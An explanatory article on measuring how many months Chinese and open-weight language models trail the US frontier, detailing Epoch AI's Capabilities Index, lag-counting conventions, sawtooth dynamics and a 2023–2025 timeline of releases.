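# How many months separate countries at the AI frontier: the measured lag since 2023 and the forecasts of where it goes

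## What it means for one country to be months behind another

Since 2023, the most capable large language models, the kind behind services such as ChatGPT, have come first from companies in the United States. Companies elsewhere, above all in China, have released models of about the same ability months later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that China lagged the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Other estimates differ, partly because researchers define "months behind" in different ways.

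The frontier is the highest capability that any released model has reached by a given date. Each country also has its own frontier. China's frontier in any month is the level of the best model a Chinese company has released by then. A frontier never falls, but the model that sets it changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a single score, for about a year from March 2023. After GPT-4 lost first place in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, as The Decoder reported in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

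A lag is the number of months between one country reaching a level of capability and another country reaching the same level. If the first American model at some level appears in January and the first Chinese one in August, the lag is seven months. The lag can differ from level to level, so at the next one up it may be four months or ten.

Seven laboratories recur in these comparisons. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic, also in San Francisco, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, makes the Qwen models. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes GLM.

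In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second on the index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They also wrote that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work.

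### Why people count in months

The other way to compare two countries is the score gap, the difference between their best models on one test at one date, in points or per cent. It is easier to measure than a lag because it takes only two scores and no history. But eight points mean little to anyone who doesn't know the scale, and they don't mean the same thing on another test, whereas a month is the same unit on every test. A lag also estimates how long a capability stays in one country, which a score gap can't show and which a government wants to know if it has to prepare for other countries having it too.

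The table illustrates the difference with an invented example in which two countries, a leader and a follower, improve their models over two years. In every row, the follower has the ability the leader had six months earlier, so the lag is six months throughout. The left half gives their models' scores on a scale with no maximum, and the right half gives the same models' scores on a test with a maximum of 100.

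| Date | Leader, scale with no top | Follower | Score gap | Leader, test out of 100 | Follower | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | 96 | 4 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| July, year 1 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| January, year 2 | 108 | 104 | 4 | 97 | 90 | 7 |
| July, year 2 | 116 | 108 | 8 | 99 | 97 | 2 |
| January, year 3 | 124 | 116 | 8 | 99 | 99 | 0 |

The delay between the two countries stays the same on both the left and the right, but the score gap changes. After January of year 2, the leader doubles its pace from 4 points every half-year to 8, and the follower does the same half a year later. On the left, the score gap doubles, so a reader who saw only the gap would conclude that the follower was falling further behind. On the right, the gap shrinks from 30 points to nothing because both countries end up answering every question correctly, and a reader who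 saw only that test would conclude that the follower had caught up.

The wider gap on the left does mean that the leader's best model is now further above the follower's best than it was, and someone choosing a model today may care more about that than about dates.

According to Epoch AI, the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer), compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. A seven-month lag is a gap of about 8 points at the faster pace and about 3.5 at the slower one.

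GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, is a good example of the vanishing gap. The technology analyst firm RedMonk (2026) tracked scores on it, starting with GPT-3.5 in December 2022. Within 16 months the best models had effectively solved it, and by late 2024 a DeepSeek model matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet at about 96 per cent, which shows only that both could do grade-school maths.

A lag in months and a gap in points can give quite different impressions of the same model on the same day. In June 2026, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used Artificial Analysis's scores to calculate that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, at 51 points, had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60. GLM-5.2 was therefore 3.4 months behind by one measure and nine points behind by the other.

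### Building models and using them

Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to build models of a given level. A lag measures how fast that ability spreads between two countries. Adoption is the spread of the models' use, and a country can be near the top in one and far behind in the other.

The United Arab Emirates is the clearest case. In the first quarter of 2026 it had the highest adoption in the world, 70.1 per cent of the working-age population, as Microsoft reported in *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). The United States came 21st with 31.3 per cent. By September the Emirates had reached 73.3 per cent, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). Yet when Microsoft listed the countries with a model among the world's top 200, in its *AI Diffusion Report*, it found only seven, and the Emirates was not one of them. (Microsoft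 calls its measure of use "AI diffusion", which invites exactly this confusion. What it counts is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period.)

A country's use of AI can run far ahead of its ability to build it, partly because some developers give their models away. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, and anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify the model within the terms of its licence. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the developer's own app or a paid connection for programmers (an API). DeepSeek offered both an open licence and a free chatbot, and The Decoder's *UAE leads with 64% AI adoption rate* describes how its use then grew in Africa. That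 growth counts as adoption, because downloading DeepSeek's R1 model does not give a user the skill, data or computing power to make the next one.

At the end of 2025, nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American frontier models were closed, so Epoch AI found that the gap between the two countries closely resembled the gap between open and closed models generally. Writers often use one gap as a stand-in for the other, but this is imprecise because OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen3.7-Max scores 153.2 on the ECI and Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 scores 152.7, so a comparison of open with closed models would group the stronger of these two Chinese models with the American ones.

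Epoch AI has measured the gap between open and closed models in both months and points. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, and by 8 points. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points. Simple division doesn't convert points into months, since at 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The four-month and 8-point figures can both be right because the frontier moves in jumps and the result also depends on when a method treats two models as equal.

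In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to produce similar answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek openly did this with its own R1 model. It further trained a mid-sized Qwen model from Alibaba on text R1 had produced, and published the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Distillation doesn't require access to the strong model's weights, so it can also work on closed models, which is why it comes up in arguments about the lag.

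### What the phrase leaves open

Anyone who writes that a country is some number of months behind has made several choices along the way, and often doesn't mention them.

The measured lag depends partly on which model counts as a country's best. Researchers have to decide whether to include closed Chinese models, and which version to use when a laboratory sells the same model in several strengths. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day in April 2026, and Epoch AI scores them at 158.6 and 161.3. At its usual pace, the frontier takes a little over two months to advance that far, so leaving out the Pro version noticeably lowers the American frontier used in the comparison.

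The measured lag depends on which date is used for each model, because a laboratory can finish, announce and release a model months apart. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. A lag behind o3 is therefore almost four months longer if measured from the announcement than from the release, a large difference when the average lag is seven months. Epoch uses release dates, which are the practical choice because outsiders rarely know when a laboratory had a model working internally. But release dates make a laboratory that tests for a long time before release look later than it was. The published lag is too short if American laboratories hold their models back longer than Chinese ones do, and too long if the reverse is true.

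The lag also depends on which skills are measured. An index such as the ECI averages over many skills, and a country can be close behind in one and far behind in another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the example of a test in which models reason about furniture assembly from photographs of half-built IKEA pieces. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on that test, compared with four on the overall index. This example compares open and closed models, not countries, but a national lag can vary in the same way.

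The last choice is which country a laboratory belongs to. This is undisputed for most laboratories, but harder for Google DeepMind. Its founders started it in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and its headquarters are still in London, as Fortune (2025) notes. In a report covered by Verdict, former prime minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague called it a "US-owned and funded entity", as a warning about how much Britain depends on it. Its work also draws on two teams. In a post that appears in *Google DeepMind Gemini*, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said the name, Latin for "twins", refers to the two groups that worked together on the model, Google's own Brain team and the old DeepMind team.

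Epoch AI does not assign Google DeepMind's models to countries consistently. It lists Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom in the data for its comparison of the United States and China, but under the United States alone in its later table on GPT-4's long lead. Its table on the speed of progress lists Gemini under both countries again, but lists Gopher and Chinchilla, which DeepMind built in 2021 and 2022, under the United Kingdom alone.

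This hardly matters for the lag between the United States and China. Gemini 3 Pro took the top ECI score on 18 November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about the same on 11 December, so without Google DeepMind the United States would have reached that level about three weeks later.

If Gemini is British, the United Kingdom held the world frontier that November, and Epoch's statement that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States is wrong. Microsoft appears not to count it as British. Its table of how far each country's best model is from the frontier was reported by Campus Technology in *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). The United States comes first at zero months, followed by China at 5.3, South Korea at 5.9 and then France. The United Kingdom is among Microsoft's seven countries but not in the first four, which would be hard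 to explain if Gemini counted as British. If the list runs in order, Microsoft puts Britain between six and 11 months behind.

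## How a lag in months is calculated

Calculating the months between two models requires a measure of the level each one reached. No single benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks) can provide this for long. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks, like GSM8K, saturate within one to three years and then no longer separate the best models. Epoch therefore bases all its estimates in months on the ECI.

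### One scale from many benchmarks

Item Response Theory is a set of statistical methods for comparing students who took different exams, some harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, applies a similar method to AI, with models in place of students and benchmarks in place of exams. The method puts the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks on the same numerical scale.

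Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current version. Each model has a capability *C*, which is its ECI score. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as models improve. Epoch compares two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles on a grid) with a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the ECI should go from 39 to 59 per cent on WeirdML, but from 25 to 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. The same difference in capability between two countries could therefore produce a gap of 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, a distortion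 the index is meant to correct.

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, along with how noisy each benchmark is, using only benchmark scores. It does not use release dates, countries or computing power, so the estimates do not depend on an assumption that newer models are better or that American ones lead. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent to get an ECI, because a score near zero or 100 is poor evidence of how good a model is.

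Epoch sets the index's scale by fixing two scores, 130 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* specifies that the GPT-5 score is for medium effort. The numbers are arbitrary, and only the differences between them are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, a research organisation. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete about half the time.

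Every other score comes with a 90 per cent credible interval, the range that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability if the statistical model is right. The two anchors have no interval because Epoch fixed their scores by definition, and the other intervals describe positions relative to them. In the table behind its estimate of the frontier's pace, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 a score of 126.2, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and DeepSeek's R1 a score of 139.7, with an interval from 137.3 to 140.8. At 14 points a year, R1's interval alone covers three months of progress at the frontier, which is large compared with a lag of only a few months.

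The index also shares the faults of the tests that go into it. Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks and may report only their favorable results. Epoch AI tries to limit the effect of selective reporting by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards. A model that is excellent in one field and ordinary elsewhere can get a low ECI.

### Epoch's count for the United States and China

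The notes at the end of Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries set out the procedure.

1. For each country, Epoch finds the models that had the country's highest ECI when they came out. All other models drop out of the calculation.
2. It removes the earliest model from each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B for the United States and Baichuan1-7B for China. The data start in January 2023, so these models come first only because of where the data begin, and they were probably not at the true frontier.
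3. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score so far and works out how long ago the American frontier was last no higher than that. Scores less than 1 point apart count as equal.
4. It repeats this for every day on which both countries have a value.

Epoch used this method to calculate a mean lag of seven months and a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model surpassed it.

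Step 3 is somewhat unclear about the date from which a lag is counted. Read literally, it starts R1's lag on 16 December 2024, the day before OpenAI released o1, because that was the last day the American frontier was no higher than R1. The lag at R1's release would then be little more than a month, but Epoch reports no gap shorter than four months. Epoch probably counts every lag from the release of the model that China caught up with, as it does in its GPT-4 example.

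The 1-point tolerance can greatly affect the measured lag. According to Epoch's notes, no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the table behind those notes, o3 has 146.8 points, and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an Alibaba model from July 2025, has 145.3. With a tolerance of 2 points instead of 1, China would have caught up with o3 in 3.3 months.

New data can have the same effect as a new tolerance. Epoch AI refits the whole index as results come in, so a model's score may shift even if nobody has retested it. In Epoch's later table, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has risen from 145.1 to 146.1 and o3 only from 146.8 to 147.1, which brings the difference just inside the tolerance. By the same rule, China did catch up with o3 in November 2025, after 6.7 months.

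### One model, three lags

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test case because its score falls almost halfway between those of two American models. In Epoch's later table, OpenAI's o1-mini (12 September 2024) has 136.64 points, R1 (20 January 2025) has 139.72 and OpenAI's o1 (17 December 2024) has 142.67. The figures below for how far behind China was on the day R1 came out are calculated from those scores and dates. Epoch did not publish them.

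R1's lag is 130 days, or about 4.3 months, when counted from o1-mini, the best American model it had beaten. The lag falls to 34 days, or about 1.1 months, when counted from o1, the next American model up.

Interpolation gives a lag in between, of about 2.7 months. R1's score is 51 per cent of the way from o1-mini's to o1's, and o1 came out 96 days after o1-mini. If American capability had risen at a constant rate between the two releases, it would have reached R1's level after 49 days, at the end of October 2024.

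The older table gives slightly different scores for all three models but the same lag of 2.7 months. Taking R1's score from the older table and the other two from the newer one gives 2.9 months. Mixing the tables is an easy mistake to make, and though the error is only about a week here, it could be larger in other cases.

None of these numbers is the only correct one, because the lag depends on the capability level at which it is measured. The United States first had a model at o1-mini's level in September 2024 and China first had one in January 2025, so the lag at that level was 4.3 months. The first American model at R1's level or above was o1, so the lag at R1's level was 1.1 months. Both figures follow from the ordinary definition of a lag. Interpolation also assumes that progress continued smoothly between releases. This may be roughly true of the work inside a laboratory, but no one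 outside OpenAI could use a model of R1's level in October 2024.

Each way of counting has a bias. Starting from the beaten model ignores the 3 points by which R1 beat o1-mini, so it tends to make the follower look slow when the leader's releases are far apart. Starting from the next model up can make the follower look almost level just because the leader has recently made a big jump. Interpolation seems the fairest guess for a model whose score falls in the middle of a jump. Epoch's convention, which the calculations below follow, requires no guess about what happened between releases.

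### Why the lag looks like a saw

While the follower releases nothing better, the best American model it has matched gets older, so the lag grows by a month every month. When the follower releases a better model, the lag drops in a single day. On a graph, the lag forms a sawtooth, with long slopes up and sudden falls.

The table shows the lag for the four months before R1, again calculated from Epoch's later scores. The lag runs from the release of the latest American frontier model whose score a Chinese model had equalled or beaten.

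| Date | Best Chinese model | American model it had matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, released that day | GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 4.2 |
| 25 December 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | 7.4 |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, released that day | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024) | 6.2 |
| 19 January 2025 | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.0 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, released that day | o1-mini (12 September 2024) | 4.3 |

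The measured change in the lag depends on which dates are compared. China's lag was 4.3 months on 19 September 2024, 7.4 months on 25 December, and 4.3 months again on 20 January 2025, when R1 was released. Measured to the R1 release, the lag therefore fell by 3.1 months from December but did not change from September. By 20 February it had risen to 5.3 months without any setback in China.

Lags measured on two dates can show a trend only if both dates fall at the same point in the release cycle. One can compare the peaks just before a release, which here are 7.4 and 7.0 months. One can also compare the low points, although these vary too, and DeepSeek-V3 brought the lag down only to 6.2 months. The safest choice is to average the lag over every day of a long period, as Epoch does for the United States and China. That period should cover several Chinese releases, because a two-month average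 may include only days when the lag was rising.

China's lag is lowest just after a new Chinese model comes out, which is also when people tend to ask how far behind China is. Articles published on the day of a big Chinese release therefore tend to report a shorter lag than those published after several months without one.

The table also depends on which edition of the scores is used. In the older edition, the December 2024 and March 2025 versions of DeepSeek-V3 share a score of 136.5, which would put the December version level with o1-mini. China would then have reached that level before R1, about 3.4 months after the United States. In the newer edition, the two versions have separate scores of 133.1 and 137.1, so the December model's score no longer reflects work that DeepSeek did later.

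### Dividing points by pace

There is a quicker method that needs no list of past models. It divides the score gap by the speed of the frontier:

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{score gap}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

If the gap is 8 points and the frontier gains 14 points a year, the lag is 6.9 months. At 15 points a year, it is 6.4 months.

The formula gives a plausible lag for R1. On the day of its release, R1 was 2.95 points behind o1, which at 14 points a year is 2.5 months, close to the 2.7 from interpolation. But the formula's results varied widely in the weeks before. On 16 December 2024, China's best model was 7.6 points behind o1-mini, or 6.5 months. OpenAI released o1 the next day, and the calculated lag jumped to 11.7 months. It fell to 8.2 months with DeepSeek-V3 at the end of December and to 2.5 with R1 in January. Counting from matched models gives 7.1,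 7.2, 6.2 and 4.3 months for the same four dates.

A lag counted from matched models keeps growing at its usual rate when the leader releases a new model. The leader's jump shows up only later, if the follower takes a long time to match it. A lag calculated by division changes as soon as either side releases a model and stays flat between releases. Measuring from a line fitted through the American models, instead of from the latest one, would smooth out the leader's jumps but not the follower's.

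The choice of pace matters even more. An 8-point gap is 6.9 months at Epoch's average of 14 points a year, but 16 months at the 6 points a year that Epoch found for models that don't reason. Strictly, the right pace is the leader's pace over the points that the follower still has to gain. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1 in December, the American frontier rose by almost 14 points in seven months, about 1.7 times as fast as the average. Because the formula uses the average, it gave a lag of 11.7 months on the day o1 came out, although China had already matched GPT-4o, which was only 7.2 months old.

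The formula also assumes that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but notes that other things people care about need not rise linearly with the score. Dividing the score gap by the pace of progress is still useful as a check, or when only two scores are available, but the result should be reported with the assumed pace, which is often omitted.

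### Why open models seem closer than China

Epoch's estimate of the lag between open and closed models was about three months in October 2025 and about four in May 2026. These figures look odd next to the seven-month lag for China, because the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

The methods explain much of the difference.

| Comparison | Period | The follower has caught up when | Average over | Lag | Score gap |
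|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | the difference is not statistically significant | ECI levels | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) | 7 points (0 to 14) |
| China and United States | 2023 to end of 2025 | it is within 1 point | days | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | not given |
| Open and closed, May 2026 | 1 January to 28 May 2026 | it does better in at least 5% of resamples | days | 4 months | 8 points (7 to 11) |

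The third column probably matters most. For the 2026 study, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from the real benchmark results and recalculated the index for each one. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these resamples. This rule is generous, because an open model can score lower in 94 resamples out of 100 and still count as having caught up.

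Epoch also reports the average lag under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to score higher than the closed one. The lag then grows from four months to six. This change in the definition of "caught up" closes most of the gap between the open-model lag and China's seven-month lag.

Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6, from 20 April 2026, shows how this works. In that study's table it has 151.6 points, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has 153.5. On scores alone, Kimi had not caught up with Gemini, and the clock would start from an older and weaker American model. In the later table that model is GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, which gives 6.4 months. But the intervals of Kimi and Gemini overlap heavily. If the generous rule treats the two as level, the lag is 5.0 months. (This is arithmetic too, and Epoch doesn't say how this particular pair came out.)

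Epoch AI's October 2025 study was also generous, counting DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up with GPT-4 even though it scored 125 to GPT-4's 126, because the difference wasn't statistically significant. The confidence intervals for models of that period are several points wide, so this rule can treat models a few points apart as equal. The rule is defensible, since perhaps nobody should claim that one model is better if the data can't show it. But with fewer test results, the intervals widen and more pairs of models count as equal, so the measured lag can shrink even if the follower hasn't improved.

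Some open models come from outside China. In the summer of 2024 the best one was American, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out a month earlier, and there was no gap between open and closed models until o1-mini appeared in September. This shortens the average lag for open models but not for China. Both studies found a lag of about 14 months at GPT-4's level, where the open model that caught up was Chinese.

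The studies also average differently. The October study averaged over levels of the ECI, so every point on the scale counted equally, while the other two averaged over days. A daily average gives heavy weight to a long wait because it spans many days, whereas an average over levels gives heavy weight to a release that jumps several points because it covers more of the scale. It is hard to tell from the published notes whether this raised or lowered the measured lags.

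The 2026 study covers five months, which include no wait comparable to the one for GPT-4. Epoch describes its four-month lag as slightly larger than the earlier estimate of three months. This is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because the earlier estimate has an interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months and the method changed between the two.

The generous rule also explains why dividing Epoch's 8-point gap by 14 points a year gives more than six months rather than four. The 8 points are the difference between the best scores, with no allowance for uncertainty, while the four months include a large one. Under the strict rule the lag is six months, and the small remaining difference is no larger than one would expect from rounding and from a frontier that moves in jumps. The 90 per cent interval for the score gap, 7 to 11 points, corresponds to 6.0 to 9.4 months at the same rate. Epoch's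 six-month figure for open models is therefore the better one to compare with a lag obtained by division.

Epoch thinks even its own figure may be too low, for two reasons, both of which still apply under the strict rule. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. The leading closed laboratories also don't always release their best models, for safety, business or competitive reasons.

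### Other scales, other gaps

Everything so far is based on one index. Other groups choose different tests and combine them differently. These groups include two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project from the AI safety research programme SPAR, examined how much these choices matter by tracking 447 models and measuring the gap between the best American and the best Chinese ones with three metrics. The results ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent, a nearly fivefold difference that SPAR attributes to the method. These are gaps in scores, not months, so they can't be compared with Epoch's seven months, and they don't imply that a lag in months would vary fivefold. Still, depending on the metric, a writer could honestly report either that China was almost level or that the gap was nearly five times as large.

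SPAR also checked the reliability of developers' own scores by comparing 194 of them with independent scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The self-reported scores were higher by 5.0 percentage points on average (95 per cent interval 3.5 to 6.6). This gap didn't differ significantly between American and Chinese laboratories (p = 0.29). That is some evidence against the common suspicion that Chinese scores in particular are inflated, but not very strong evidence, because 194 cases spread over many laboratories and tests may be too few to reveal a modest difference.

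If self-reported scores are inflated by 5 points, the error roughly cancels out when both countries' scores come from developers. When one country's scores come from developers and the other's from independent testers, the mismatch alone can be as large as most of the gaps SPAR measured. This mismatch is hard to avoid. SPAR could check self-reported scores against independent ones on only 15 of the 291 benchmarks it found.

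## From GPT-4 to the end of 2025: did the lag shrink?

### The wait for GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it on the ECI until DeepSeek-V2 on 7 May 2024. That lag of almost 14 months is the longest in Epoch AI's record. The lag has plainly shrunk since 2023, but it is much harder to say whether it was still shrinking during 2025.

Chinese developers started far behind. GPT-4 has 125.8 points in the December 2025 edition of the index, which Epoch used to compare the two countries. Baichuan2-13B, the best Chinese model in early September 2023, has 100.2. Alibaba's Qwen-14B reached 111.8 later that month, and Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI, reached 117.3 in November. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5.

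The best Chinese score rose 25 points in those eight months and the best American score rose less than two, so China caught up partly because American progress was slow. By Epoch's release dates, the best American model when DeepSeek-V2 came out was a version of GPT-4 Turbo with 127.2 points. Epoch also estimates that training GPT-4 took about 21 times as many arithmetic operations as training DeepSeek-V2.

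DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.2 points below GPT-4 and counts as having caught up only because Epoch allows a 1-point tolerance. The first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released on 19 September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. The credible intervals for DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-4 are each at least ten points wide, so the data aren't precise enough to determine which date is right, but the lag is well over a year by either date.

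Qwen2.5-72B also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had been released four months earlier. The lag therefore fell from more than a year to about four months during 2024, before DeepSeek was widely known outside the field.

### DeepSeek-R1 and "three to six months"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 34 days after OpenAI released its competing reasoning model, o1. The following week the chipmaker Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest such loss in American history, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025). The press called R1's release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that surprised the United States in 1957. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of the download charts.

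A share price is poor evidence about a lag, though. The commentator thezvi pointed out in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* that anyone who wants to run R1 has to buy more chips, including Nvidia's, and suggested that much of the sell-off might have been related to American policy announcements. On the ECI, R1 only brought the lag back to about four months, its level in September 2024.

R1 showed that a Chinese laboratory could build a strong reasoning model about four months after OpenAI released its first ones. This was useful to know because the method was new and nobody could be sure how quickly it would spread. But the result concerned only one technique, and many people took it as evidence about the whole race.

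In May 2025, Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, estimated that Chinese generative models were probably three to six months behind American ones and that the lag was shortening. It based this on benchmarks, the views of industry experts and Elo scores. Elo is a rating system from chess in which players gain points by beating opponents, and gain more for beating strong ones. Chatbots usually compete by answering the same question, and users vote for the better answer. Recorded Future listed the top American and Chinese Elo scores for each month, so readers can see when each country first reached a given rating.

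Votes have an advantage over fixed tests because developers can't train on the questions in advance. But votes reward answers that people like, and they give little evidence of whether a model can finish a long piece of work.

Recorded Future's estimate of "three to six months" fits the day of R1's release much better than 8 May, when the report was published. By then R1 was three and a half months old, no Chinese model had clearly improved on it, and the lag was 7.8 months by Epoch's ECI scores. The report's word "shortening" is right compared with 2023, but those scores give no sign that the lag had shortened since September 2024.

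David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, gave the same range in mid-2025. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* quotes him as saying that "since the launch of DeepSeek" the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead". That estimate covered only models. In chips, he put Nvidia about two years ahead of its Chinese rival Huawei, and he thought Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the most advanced chips, was several years ahead of its Chinese equivalent, SMIC. Sacks gave no method, so his figure can't count as a second measurement, but it is plausible, since the lag on the ECI moved between 4.0 and 7.2 months from the end of May to the end of August.

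The same article cites figures from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, that seem to show China catching up quickly. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and language understanding, the American lead fell from 17.5 per cent at the end of 2023 to 0.3 per cent in 2024. On MMMU, a test of general reasoning, it fell from 13.5 to 8.1 per cent. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, R1 scored higher than any American model.

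These figures measure gaps in scores rather than in time, and scores on at least the MMLU tests were nearing the maximum. In CAISI's tests, R1 scores 87.5 per cent on MMLU-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, released more than six months later, scores 89.8, so similar scores on that test are compatible with a lag of half a year. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the related complaint to Fox Business that AI is very good at learning to do well on any given test. The Stanford figures also stop at 2024, so they don't show whether the lag shrank in 2025.

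### The releases of 2025

The table shows the lag through 2025. The lags and gaps are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates, and Epoch did not publish them. As before, each lag is counted from the release of the matched American model. Scores within 1 point count as a match.

| Date in 2025 | Best Chinese model | American model it had matched | Lag in months | Score gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
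| 20 January | DeepSeek-R1, released that day | o1-mini (12 September 2024) | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| 27 May | DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, level | o1-mini | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 28 May | R1 update, released that day | o1 (17 December 2024) | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| 24 July | R1 update | o1 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 25 July | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released that day | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 31 December | Qwen3-235B-Thinking and Qwen3-Max, level | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.2 | 8.7 |

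The measured lag more than doubled between January and December and halved between late May and late July, but both comparisons are between a peak and a low.

The lag's low points were 4.3 months in January, 5.3 in May and 4.0 in July, and its peaks were 8.4 months in May, 7.2 in July and 9.2 in December. The January and July lows are nearly the same, and the December peak is slightly higher than the May peak. The score gap follows the same pattern, with lows of 3.0 points in January and 3.5 in July, and peaks of 7.4 points in May and 8.7 in December.

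The daily lag averaged 6.3 months from R1's release to the end of June and 6.6 months from July to December. The scores are uncertain by two or three points, which is too much to establish a difference of nine or ten days, so on this evidence the lag was steady in 2025.

After Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July, however, three Chinese laboratories released four more strong models, and none raised the Chinese frontier by more than a few hundredths of a point. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 144.7 the same month, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking 145.1 in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 144.6 in December. Over the same months the American frontier rose by about 5 points, more than half of that when Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November.

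So the lag had not started to fall by the end of December. The earlier peaks ended when a better Chinese model came out, but none had by then. Epoch's table has no entries after 17 December, and the final row assumes that no better Chinese model appeared in the last two weeks of the year.

### What counts as level

The table's results depend on the 1-point tolerance, most obviously in May. The updated R1 has 141.8 points and o1 has 142.3, so the update counts as having caught up despite its lower score. Without the tolerance, its release would not have reduced the lag, which would have kept growing and passed ten months in July.

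The July result is also uncertain, because the credible intervals of Qwen3-235B-Thinking (141.9 to 148.4) and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 (144.5 to 148.8) mostly overlap. If the two models are level, the lag in July was the 3.3 months mentioned earlier instead of 4.0, and the lag at the end of December was 8.5 months instead of 9.2. The low point would then have fallen from 4.3 months to 3.3, which would suggest that the lag was shrinking.

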